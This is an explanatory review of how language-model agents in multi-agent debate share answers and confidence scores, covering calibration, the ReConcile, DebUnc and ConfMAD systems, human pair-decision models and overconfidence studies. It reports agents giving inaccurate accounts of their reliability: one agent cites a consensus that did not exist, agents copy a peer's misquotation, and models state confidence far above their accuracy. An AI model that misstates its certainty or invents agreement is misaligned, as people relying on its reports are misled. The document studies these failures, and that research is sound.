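# Confidence exchange and conformity among interacting language-model agents

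## How language models exchange answers and confidence

In confidence exchange, several language models show one another their answers, and how confident each is, before the group settles on a result. Conformity is a change in one model's answer towards an answer that others have given. Researchers study the two together because a model that reads another's confident answer can use it to correct a wrong answer or can abandon a correct one.

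A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can give different answers. An *agent* is one running instance of a model that gives its own answer and can read the answers of others. Its *peers* are the agents whose answers it reads. In many experiments, a peer is only a line of text the experimenter wrote into the prompt, the model's input.

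Developers run agents in groups hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Two people who tell each other how sure they are can sometimes decide better than the more accurate of the two would alone. A group of models should likewise be compared with its *best member*, the agent that is most accurate alone over the whole task. If the group beats its average member but not its best one, letting the best one answer would have worked at least as well.

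### One question, three agents

The usual procedure is *multi-agent debate*, in which agents answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and revise their own, for one or more rounds. *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) includes a complete debate among three copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The question, from a large set of multiple-choice exam questions called MMLU, asks which of four lists of clinical signs best fits a disease of the heart's mitral valve. In the first round, Agent 1 correctly answered A, while Agents 2 and 3 answered C.

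Each agent then received the full text of the other two responses, each with a confidence level from 1 to 10, and a request for an updated answer. For this demonstration, Yoffe and colleagues set the levels from the answer key, giving right answers a 10 and wrong answers a 1. Agent 1 kept A. Agents 2 and 3 each received an A at level 10 and a C at level 1. Agent 3 switched to A, but Agent 2 stayed with C, citing a nonexistent consensus among the other agents. In the last round, Agent 2 received two A's, both at level 10, and switched too, so the final vote was unanimous for A.

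The reasoning was much worse than the result. Agent 1 misquoted option A as describing a long heart murmur instead of a short one, and the other two agents copied both the error and the answer letter. All three ended up endorsing a list of signs that matches none of the four options. The confidence labels probably influenced the agents more than the arguments did.

Agents 2 and 3 each made a *beneficial revision*, a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. The opposite change is a *harmful revision*. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the procedure, includes an example. In one problem, a concertgoer estimates the audience at 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. Agent 1 divided 48 by 1.2 and got 40, the right answer. Agent 2 took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. After the exchange, Agent 1 explained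 why Agent 2's method was mistaken but used it anyway, and both agents settled on 38.

### Voting without talking

A correct answer at the end of a debate does not show that the discussion helped, because several independent answers are already better than one. The baseline is a *majority vote*, which takes the most common answer among the agents' first attempts, before they read each other's responses. On the heart-valve question that vote gives C, which is wrong, so the exchange corrected the group's answer, with help from the answer key.

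*Debate or Vote* (2025) formally compares voting with debate. Agent *i*'s first answer is *y*(*i*, 0), and its answer after *T* rounds of debate is *y*(*i*, *T*). A vote applies a counting rule to the *N* agents' first answers, and a debate that ends with a vote applies the same rule to their answers after round *T*. If both start from the same first answers, any difference in accuracy comes from communication.

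Du and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare debate with a vote, with three agents and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic expressions, a single agent got 67% right, the vote 69% and the debate 82%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The arithmetic gain is large, but the four-problem gap between vote and debate on word problems is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. Debate also needs more computation. Three agents that revise once require six runs of the model, while the vote requires three, and a vote among six would be harder to beat. Theorists have since proved that, under idealised assumptions, plain debate does not improve on the vote on average.

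The rule that ends a debate can affect its accuracy even if the agents talk in the same way. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), rules that keep agents refining their answers until they agree improved results on knowledge questions by 2.8%, while voting rules improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2%.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts the ways of estimating a model's confidence into three families. The simplest is to ask the model, which gives its *stated confidence* as a number, say from 0 to 100, or as a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings aren't public, but it is coarse. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites tests in which more than 75% of responses on a 0–100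 scale fell on just three values.

Another way is to read the probabilities that the model computed while it produced the answer. For a multiple-choice question one can take the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For an answer of several tokens, a common formula multiplies their probabilities and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36, or 0.6. One can also compute the entropy at each token,

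H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where the sum runs over every token *x* in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so a high average means an unsure model. According to Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, measures of this kind tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. The drawback is access, since many commercial models do not release their token probabilities.

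The remaining methods measure agreement across repeated samples. If a model gives the same answer in seven out of ten runs on a question, its confidence in that answer is 70%. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require ten runs, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will have a confidence of 100%.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure can be good in two separate respects. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. (Psychologists often call it sensitivity.)

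Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. Model X assigns 70% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for identifying the 30 mistakes. Model Y assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 97.8%, almost 28 points above its accuracy, so it is badly overconfident. But anyone who knows this pattern can identify every mistake, because only the wrong answers have 95% confidence.

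Each property has a standard measure. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. With groups ten points wide, the error is 0 for Model X and 27.8 points for Model Y. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for Model X, no better than chance, and a perfect 1 for Model Y.

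Two agents can pool confidence usefully only if their numbers share a common scale, in addition to separating right answers from wrong ones. For a single model, this separation, called discrimination, seems to be what matters, since its numbers can always be rescaled afterwards. But suppose Model Y, which attaches 95% to its wrong answers and more to its right ones, works with Model Z, which attaches 60% to its wrong answers and 90% to its right ones. Both discriminate perfectly, but if the group follows the higher number when they disagree, it will choose Model Y's answer even when that answer is wrong. The simplest way to put both agents on a common scale is to calibrate them.

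### Conformity

In the early 1950s, the American psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic demonstration of conformity in people. He asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, while people judging alone almost never made that mistake.

In language models, "conformity" describes an agent's behaviour, whatever its motive. An agent conforms if it switches its answer because a peer has pointed out an arithmetic slip or simply because three peers disagree with it. Only experiments that vary the reasons peers give, the number of peers or their apparent standing can distinguish these cases.

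Du and colleagues noticed in 2023 that their agents were rather "agreeable". They suspected that this came from the later stages of training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and to produce responses that people rate highly. Agents held on to their own solutions for longer when the prompt asked them to treat the other agents' opinions as additional advice than when it asked for an update based on those opinions. Debates with the "advice" wording took more rounds to converge and ended in better answers.

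### How confidence entered debate

In the original debate procedure, each agent receives the others' complete responses, including their reasoning, but no confidence figures. It then writes a new response, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Du and colleagues describe agents converging on a common answer without a separate rule for weighing one agent against another. When asked directly how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, and after a debate had converged on a mistake, they affirmed it just as firmly. However, an agent was very hard to persuade on facts where many copies of the model gave the same answer, so Du and colleagues suggested that ease of persuasion might serve as a measure of confidence.

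#### ReConcile

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) replaced copies of one model with three different models (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2) and also had each agent state a confidence between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent's prompt groups the responses by answer, gives the number of agents supporting each answer, and lists every agent's explanation and stated confidence. It also includes a few examples of human explanations that had corrected the other agents' mistakes, as a guide to what might change those agents' answers. Discussion stops when all three agree or after three rounds.

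Confidence then enters a second time, in the vote. Because models state high confidence almost everywhere, Chen and colleagues stretch the top of the scale:

| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

The answer with the largest total weight wins, so one confident agent can outvote two less confident ones. Suppose two agents say "no" at 0.7 and one says "yes" at 0.95. "No" would win on raw confidence, 1.4 to 0.95, but each "no" has a weight of 0.3 and the "yes" has a weight of 0.8, so "yes" wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

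On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the weighted vote on the agents' first answers was right 74.3% of the time. After two rounds of discussion it was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the best single agent. Discussion seems to have helped, but confidence contributed only a small part. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points when Chen and colleagues removed confidence from both the prompts and the vote, and by 6.8 points when they replaced the three different models with three copies of ChatGPT. Adopting the most confident agent's answer did worse than a plain majority vote (74.7% against 77.1%). They also chose the weights after trying five options on StrategyQA and a set of maths problems, and they report results on both datasets, so part of the small advantage of weighting may come from tuning the weights to those datasets.

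#### DebUnc

Yoffe and colleagues tested DebUnc with three copies of one model. DebUnc computes each agent's uncertainty from token probabilities, mainly as average entropy, rather than asking the agent how sure it is. It then passes that uncertainty to the other agents in one of two ways.

The simpler way is to put a confidence label in the prompt, as in the heart-valve debate. DebUnc inverts each agent's uncertainty, scales the results so that they average 5, and rounds each to a whole number between 1 and 10. Uncertainties of 0.5, 1 and 1 become confidence levels of 7, 4 and 4. The levels are relative, so three agents that are all guessing each get 5, as do three agents that are all nearly certain.

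The other method conveys confidence through the model's attention weights instead of through words. When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the new one. DebUnc multiplies the weights on each agent's response by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescales them so that the responses together keep the same total. (The paper's text describes dividing by the inverse, but its formula multiplies, and only multiplying favours the surer agent.) If two responses each had 0.3 of the attention and the agents' uncertainties were 0.5 and 1, the new shares would be 0.4 and 0.2. This method requires access to the model's code, so it works only with open models. Under either method, a majority vote after the third round decides the answer, and the votes are not weighted by confidence.

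With Mistral-7B, ordinary debate was right 53% of the time, averaged over five test sets. Adding entropy labels to the prompt raised this to 54%, and attention scaling raised it to 55% at best. Yoffe and colleagues then replaced entropy with confidence taken from the answer key, as in their printed example. No real system could do this, but it shows how much the agents would gain from a perfect signal. Accuracy rose to 67% with attention scaling but only to 57% with prompt labels. The agents made little use of the labels even when they were perfect, much as Agent 2 kept its answer of C. The real entropy signal was much less accurate, with an average AUROC of about 0.63.

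#### ConfMAD

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, addressed the problem of putting different models' confidence scores on a common scale. Their system, ConfMAD, pairs GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with either Meta's Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The two models first answer separately, then take turns for two rounds, starting with GPT-4o-mini. In each turn, a model gives its reasons, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is either stated by the model or derived from the token probabilities of its answer. Agents are prompted to pay special attention to the scores. If the two still disagree at the end, the system selects the answer with the higher score.

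ConfMAD recalibrates each agent's confidence score before it enters the debate, usually with Platt scaling. This method fits a curve σ(*As* + *B*) to a separate set of questions with known answers, where *s* is the raw score, σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and *A* and *B* are the fitted numbers. The effect was clearest on MMLU with Phi-4 as partner and scores from token probabilities. Lin and Hooi examined cases where only one agent was right and the two agents' scores differed. After one round of debate, the right agent had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99 such cases, so following the more confident agent would usually have given the wrong answer. With Platt scaling, the right agent had the higher score in 100 of 174 cases. Final accuracy was 80.1% with raw scores and 83.5% with scaled ones.

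On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone answered 76.3% of questions correctly and Llama alone answered 82.0%. When the two debated without confidence scores, Llama's accuracy fell by more than five points, to 76.7%. When they debated with recalibrated scores from token probabilities, Llama's final answers were right 83.4% of the time and the pair's joint answers 83.3%, both slightly above Llama's accuracy alone.

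Part of the pair's improvement comes from how the baseline handles ties. Two agents that disagree cannot form a majority, so Lin and Hooi broke ties at random in the version without confidence, and the pair scored 78.3%, the average of its two members. Still, most of the five-point difference between the two versions is in the agents' individual answers, and only about one point comes from the rule for choosing the final answer.

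ConfMAD did not always beat the better model working alone. On BIGGSM, a set of long calculation problems, Phi-4 alone got 76.0% right, while the best version of ConfMAD pairing it with GPT-4o-mini got 74.8%. Lin and Hooi tested only two pairs of models, but Elahi and colleagues have since used ConfMAD and DebUnc as baselines in a study with 30 pairs.

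## What human pairs gain by sharing confidence, and what this predicts for groups

ConfMAD's pairs beat their better member on some tests and fell short of it on others. Human pairs show the same mixture, and for simple visual judgements, *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) gives a formula that predicts whether a pair will beat its better member. In the experiment, two people saw the same two displays in quick succession. Each display showed six striped patches for 85 milliseconds, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained that patch. If their choices differed, the two talked until they agreed on one.

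Bahrami and colleagues measured ability as *sensitivity*, meaning skill at the visual task rather than how well a person's confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They plotted how often a person chose the second display against the contrast difference between the two displays, and used the steepness of the curve as the measure. A sharp-eyed person switches from "first" to "second" over a narrow range of contrast differences, so the curve is steep. They also fitted a curve to each pair's joint answers so that they could compare the pair with its better member.

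Fifteen pairs of similarly sensitive people were reliably more sensitive together than their better member was alone. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials, and on those trials the pairs no longer had a reliable advantage. Most pairs did worse than the stronger person alone when the weaker person had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

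### A signal divided by its noise

The model that fits both results is *weighted confidence sharing*. Let *c* be the true contrast difference, positive if the odd patch is in the second display. Person 1 perceives *x*₁, which equals *c* plus random noise with standard deviation σ₁, and answers "second" if *x*₁ is positive. What that person passes on is the signal divided by its own noise,

z₁ = x₁/σ₁.

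Person 1 reports a number z₁, whose sign is their answer and whose size is their confidence. Person 2 reports z₂ in the same way, and the sign of z₁ + z₂ determines the pair's answer. When the two disagree, the pair follows the more confident person.

The pair's sensitivity follows in a few steps. Each *z* has an average of *c*/σ and a variance of 1. If the two people's noise is independent, the sum has an average of *c*(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) and a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the strength of the pair's evidence, *c*(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2, where one person alone has *c*/σ. Sensitivity *s* is proportional to 1/σ, so

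s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

A pair that shares confidence has a sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the members' individual sensitivities. Two equally sensitive people are therefore √2, or about 1.41, times as sensitive together as either is alone. An unequal pair beats its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

A weak partner can do harm because *z* combines signal and noise into one number, and the listener cannot separate them. Suppose the weaker person has noise of 2 and perceives +2, while the stronger has noise of 0.5 and perceives −0.5. They report +1 and −1, which is a tie, even though the stronger person's perception is far more precise. If both people shared their signal and noise separately, the best rule would divide each signal by the square of its noise. This would give +0.5 against −2, clearly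 favoring the stronger person's answer.

Bahrami and colleagues compared weighted confidence sharing with this fuller exchange, and with two rules under which people share only their answers. The formulas give these sensitivities for a well-matched pair and a badly matched one:

| Rule | Pair's sensitivity | Members at 1 and 0.9 | Members at 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin when answers differ | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
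| Follow the better member | larger of s₁, s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
| Share signal and noise separately | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.35 | 1.04 |

Results from well-matched pairs rule out the first two rows but barely distinguish the last two, so the second experiment needed mismatched pairs. Those pairs performed well below the last row's prediction, and their results were consistent with confidence sharing. Across all the noise conditions, the pair's gain over its better member rose linearly with the similarity of the two members, with a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74. The confidence-sharing model predicts 0.71 for both.

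Two more experiments tested whether pairs needed to talk and whether they needed to learn the right answer. In the first, members of 14 pairs saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after each trial, but could not otherwise communicate. These pairs did no better than their better member. In the second, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still beat their better member. So people did not need a record of who had been right, but they did need to convey something about their confidence on each trial.

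The samples are small, and later results are less consistent. Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020) repeated the patch task with seven pairs in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*. Four pairs did at least as well as their better member and three did worse, with only a slight trend in favour of similar partners.

### From pairs to larger groups

Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011), in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*, extended the formula to *N* people. The sum of *N* independent reports has a variance of *N*, so

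s(group) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/√N.

When members are equally able, the group gains a factor of √N, which is 2 for four people and 3 for nine. The formula is a lower bound for members of unequal ability, because a group that knew how ability was distributed could improve on the plain sum.

Now take one strong member with sensitivity 1 and *N* − 1 weaker ones with sensitivity *r*. The group beats the strong member if (1 + (N − 1)r)/√N is greater than 1, which simplifies to

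r > 1/(√N + 1).

The threshold is 0.41 for two people, 0.33 for four and 0.25 for nine. A partner at 0.4 brings a pair to 0.99, slightly below its better member, but three such partners raise a group of four to 1.10. The model therefore predicts that larger groups tolerate weak members better, which experimenters can test in teams of language models with one expert.

In these formulas, sharing confidence adds only moderately to what a group gains by voting. Migdał and colleagues calculate that a plain majority vote in a large group reaches about 80% of the sensitivity that confidence sharing gives. Three equal members reach 1.5 times the sensitivity of one member by voting and 1.73 times by sharing confidence. The order of the exchange can matter more. If people join a discussion one at a time, and the existing group counts as one person when each newcomer joins, the gain never exceeds a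 factor of 2.41, because the newcomer always has as much weight as everyone before them combined. Sixteen equal people who merge in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, reach the full factor of 4.

Denkiewicz, Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2013), in *Information-Sharing in Three Interacting Minds Solving a Simple Perceptual Task*, gave the patch task to 15 groups of three in Warsaw. On average, the groups reached 82% of the sensitivity predicted for groups that share confidence, and they did not beat their best members. The group's decision matched the majority's choice on about 255 of 288 trials and the best member's choice on 219. Denkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a third person makes discussion easier to avoid, because three people can vote on a disagreement that two would have to talk through.

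Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. Each participant watched a rapid sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. On each trial, the three group members saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent by design. Each participant then stated a confidence from 50% to 100% before the group talked.

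Meyen and colleagues compared the groups' decisions with a vote that weights each person by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that person's confidence. This is the best possible weighting if the confidences are accurate probabilities and the judgements are independent. If one person at 76% disagrees with two people at 51%, the weights are 1.15 against 0.04 each, so the group should side with the one person and be 75% sure. The groups were as accurate as this weighted vote and more accurate than a plain majority, although they weighted their members somewhat more equally than the formula does.

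The study had only seven groups and 12 trials per group, so it does not overturn the Warsaw result. The procedures also differed in ways that could affect the results. Meyen and colleagues had everyone rate their confidence numerically and made each group wait at least 30 seconds before deciding, which probably made groups less likely to settle for a quick vote. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) reviews still earlier experiments by Sorkin and colleagues, in which groups beat their individual members but gained less from added members than the model of full sharing predicts.

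### When members make the same mistakes

All these formulas assume independent noise. That is reasonable for two people judging what they see, but less so for two language models trained on much the same text. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The results below are derived from the mathematical model, not measured.

Take *N* equally sensitive members. Each report still has a variance of 1, but now every pair of members adds 2ρ to the variance of the sum, which becomes N + N(N − 1)ρ. The average of the sum has not changed, so the group's gain over one member is

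√(N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 4 members | 8 members | Limit for any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

At ρ = 0.5, no group of any size can exceed a gain of 1.41, which is the gain of an independent pair. If each member alone is right 75% of the time, eight independent members would be right 97% of the time. Eight members with ρ = 0.5 would be right about 82% of the time, slightly less than the 83% for two independent members.

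Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, that number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so eight members with ρ = 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent members.

Correlation also removes most of the larger group's tolerance for weak members. With one strong member and the rest at *r*, a group that adds up its reports now beats the strong member only if

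r > (√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ)) − 1)/(N − 1).

At ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.73 for two members, 0.72 for four and 0.71 for nine, so adding people barely lowers it. Partners with half the strong member's sensitivity would help any group of independent members, but here they make all three groups worse than the strong member alone.

### Does interaction add anything to pooling?

In the model, people finish judging before they share anything, and the exchange only combines the results. In a conversation, each person may still be making up their mind while the other talks, so the exchange could also affect how each judgment forms. Bruna, Dale and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to separate these two possibilities in *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks*. An echo state network is a small neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training only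 sets the connections to its outputs. It also receives its own output as feedback at the next time step.

The task was to identify which of nine Japanese men had recorded a vowel sound. At each of ten time steps, a network produced nine numbers, one per speaker, and a larger number meant more confidence in that speaker. For a joint decision, Bruna and colleagues added up both networks' numbers for each speaker over all ten steps and chose the speaker with the highest total. They ran every pair once with each network receiving only its own output as feedback, so that the two worked separately until the final sum, and once with both receiving the average of the two outputs at every step. They calculated the final sum the same way in both versions, so any difference in the results came from the networks' interaction during the ten steps.

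Interaction helped the simulated pairs do as well as their better member despite a larger gap in accuracy. Across 60 pairs, separate networks reached that point when the weaker one was 79% as accurate as the stronger, and interacting networks reached it at 55%. Bruna and colleagues put the human figure at 42%, but the comparison is loose because they measured the networks by percentage correct and the people by sensitivity. Pairs did worse than their better member in 72% of cases with separate networks and 53% with interacting ones, compared with 32% in the human data. The interacting pairs' rate was above half partly because many of them were mismatched on purpose.

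The advantage is harder to generalise because it came from correcting instability in some of the networks. When fed their own output, these networks drifted further from the right answer at each step. Averaging in a partner's output reduced the drift, even when both networks received identical input noise. Interaction helped much less for networks that Bruna and colleagues had trained to tolerate noisy feedback. It helped those networks more when the two partners' input noise was independent, as expected from the algebra of correlated errors.

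They also tested interacting groups of up to 16 networks. Accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points from one network to 16, with signs of levelling off, and larger groups of small networks did better than single large networks with the same total computation. But they ran only the interacting version at these sizes, so we cannot tell whether interaction beats separate pooling in a larger group. Echo state networks also exchange their complete outputs at every step, far more information than a language model conveys by writing "80% sure".

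### Four conditions to test in language models

The human experiments and the algebra suggest four things to check before expecting a group of models to gain from sharing confidence.

1. Each agent's confidence must be informative about its own answers. It need not be very informative. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, studied 29 human pairs in whom the association between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Simply following the more confident person still beat the better member when the weaker one had more than 60% of the other's sensitivity. But if confidence points the wrong way, sharing it does damage. In experiments by Asher Koriat that *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes, people kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and two heads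 were worse than one.

2. The agents' scales must be similar enough to compare. People differ widely in what they mean by the same number or phrase, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes. Giving everyone's ratings the same average and spread is a risky repair: Bang and colleagues found that it helped well-matched pairs slightly but hurt mismatched ones, probably because it erased real differences in ability. Calibration keeps those differences. If all questions are equally hard and both members report accurate probabilities, adding their log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) weights is mathematically the same as sharing signal and noise separately, and the 41% threshold disappears.

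3. Their errors must be at least partly independent. Meyen and colleagues could guarantee this by showing each person different evidence, but agents usually answer the same question from the same prompt. How dependent two models' errors are is something one has to measure, as Elahi and colleagues did for their 30 pairs.

4. Whoever reads the confidence must give it the right weight. Bang and colleagues' pairs did this to some extent: the person whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones won more of the disagreements. Pairs who saw only each other's ratings did about as well as pairs who could also talk, so bare numbers can be enough for people. They were not enough for the agents in DebUnc, which largely ignored even perfect labels.

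## How much a model's stated confidence says about its answers

The human experiments suggest four conditions for a pair to gain from sharing confidence. The first is that each member's confidence is informative about its own answers. Two studies test this in language models. In one, opposing models state confidences that are too high for both to be accurate. The other tests whether the more confident model on a question is also more often right.

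### Sixty debates with two favourites

Researchers usually need an answer key to measure overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead used 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. As each three-round debate went on, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100.

Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. If a strong model is right to rate its chance of winning at 80%, its opponent should rate its own at 20%. Accurate ratings therefore average 50% across both sides of all debates, regardless of the judge or the models' skill. The actual ratings averaged 72.9% at the start, or about 146% for the two sides combined. By the last round, the average rating was about 83%.

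The ten-point rise in average confidence is a separate error. As a debate goes on, each model has more of its opponent's arguments to take into account, and anything that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount. When one model's confidence goes up, its opponent's should therefore come down, and the average should not change.

In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides put their chances at 75% or more at the same time. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Two well-calibrated debaters could both say 75% in a particular debate if each had noticed something that the other had missed. But they could not do it often. Let *q* be the share of debates in which both sides are that confident, and *s* the share in which only one is. There are then 2q + s confident debaters per debate, and they win at most q + s times, because only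 one of two confident opponents can win. If they win at least 75% of the time, as calibration requires, then

q + s ≥ 0.75(2q + s),

which simplifies to s ≥ 2q. Since q + s cannot exceed 1, *q* is at most one third. The models' rate was almost twice that.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves, so neither side could be more skilled. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they then told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0%, though the models may have been repeating the number in the prompt. It rose to 57.1% by the end, but OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ stayed near 50%.

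All these figures concern the level of confidence, so they don't show whether the eventual winners had been more confident than the losers. If they had been, the ratings would still be useful once rescaled.

### From arguments to facts

A model's confidence that it will win a debate is different from its confidence in a fact. The outcome of a debate depends partly on the judge and the opponent, and a model told to argue one side may express confidence as part of the role. Human debaters do something similar, and Prasad and Nguyen give a figure of about 65% for them. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 23 points from the confidence a model states in its answer to a history question.

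The same arithmetic works on multiple-choice questions, because only one option is right and so a model's confidence in all the options should total 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) applies this test to six open models on four-option questions. When each option appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer, the total ranged from about 198% to 315%. When a user supplied the option, it ranged from about 135% to 243%. Much of the excess is probably a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt contains, since it appears in both versions. The paper calls the difference between the two versions an "ownership bias", and it occurs even when the model has no opponent and no side to defend. Presenting a model's own answer as if a user had written it reduced the overconfidence without any retraining.

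In ordinary question answering, models can state such high confidence that it hardly varies. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports 24,500 answers that agents gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, before debating. About 75% of the answers were right. Average stated confidence was 99.45% for the right answers and 97.20% for the wrong ones.

Confidence also tends to hold or grow when models discuss questions that have right answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and neither stated a confidence below 60%. A model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident, and one that switched to its opponent's answer usually became much more confident. Some increase after agreement is reasonable, because a second model's support is evidence that the answer is right. For the same reason, disagreement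 should have lowered the defenders' confidence at least a little.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) used debates about whether source texts support a claim to test whether confidence becomes more accurate after an exchange. Second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with correctness. Confidence did become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. However, second-round answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers with 60–70% confidence.

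Another objection to the 60 debates is that they used models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested overestimated its success on 1,140 Python tasks. Newer Claude models overestimated less, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend.

A much stronger model was still badly overconfident in August 2026, on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They later removed the problems that someone had already solved and those without a clear true-or-false statement, which left 87. The model had given itself an average 61.7% chance of solving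 these, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

The gap of 51 points probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because a list of the problems that a model rates most solvable will contain many that it has overrated. The model was better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chances of solving them. Its AUROC was 0.714, and it solved four of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or more, against five of the other 70. With only nine successes, that AUROC is about two standard errors above chance. A mathematician could reasonably use such ratings to decide which problem to give the model first. To settle a disagreement between two models about an answer, the ratings would have to show which model is more likely to be right.

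### Calibration does not settle a disagreement

Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. Each states 90% confidence on half of them and gets 90% of those right. On the other half it guesses, states 50% confidence, and gets 50% right. Both models are perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, and each model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.74. The pair uses the more confident model's answer and flips a coin if their confidence is equal.

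If both models are sure of the same 50 questions, they state the same confidence on every question. A coin flip then settles each disagreement, and the pair scores 70%, no better than either model alone. Now suppose each model is sure of 50 questions, but only 25 of these are shared. On the 25 questions where both are sure, the pair gets 90% right. On the 25 where both are guessing, it gets 50%. On the remaining 50, only one model is sure, and following that model gives 90%.

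| | Sure of the same questions | Sure of different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC of each model | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy of the pair | 70% | 80% |

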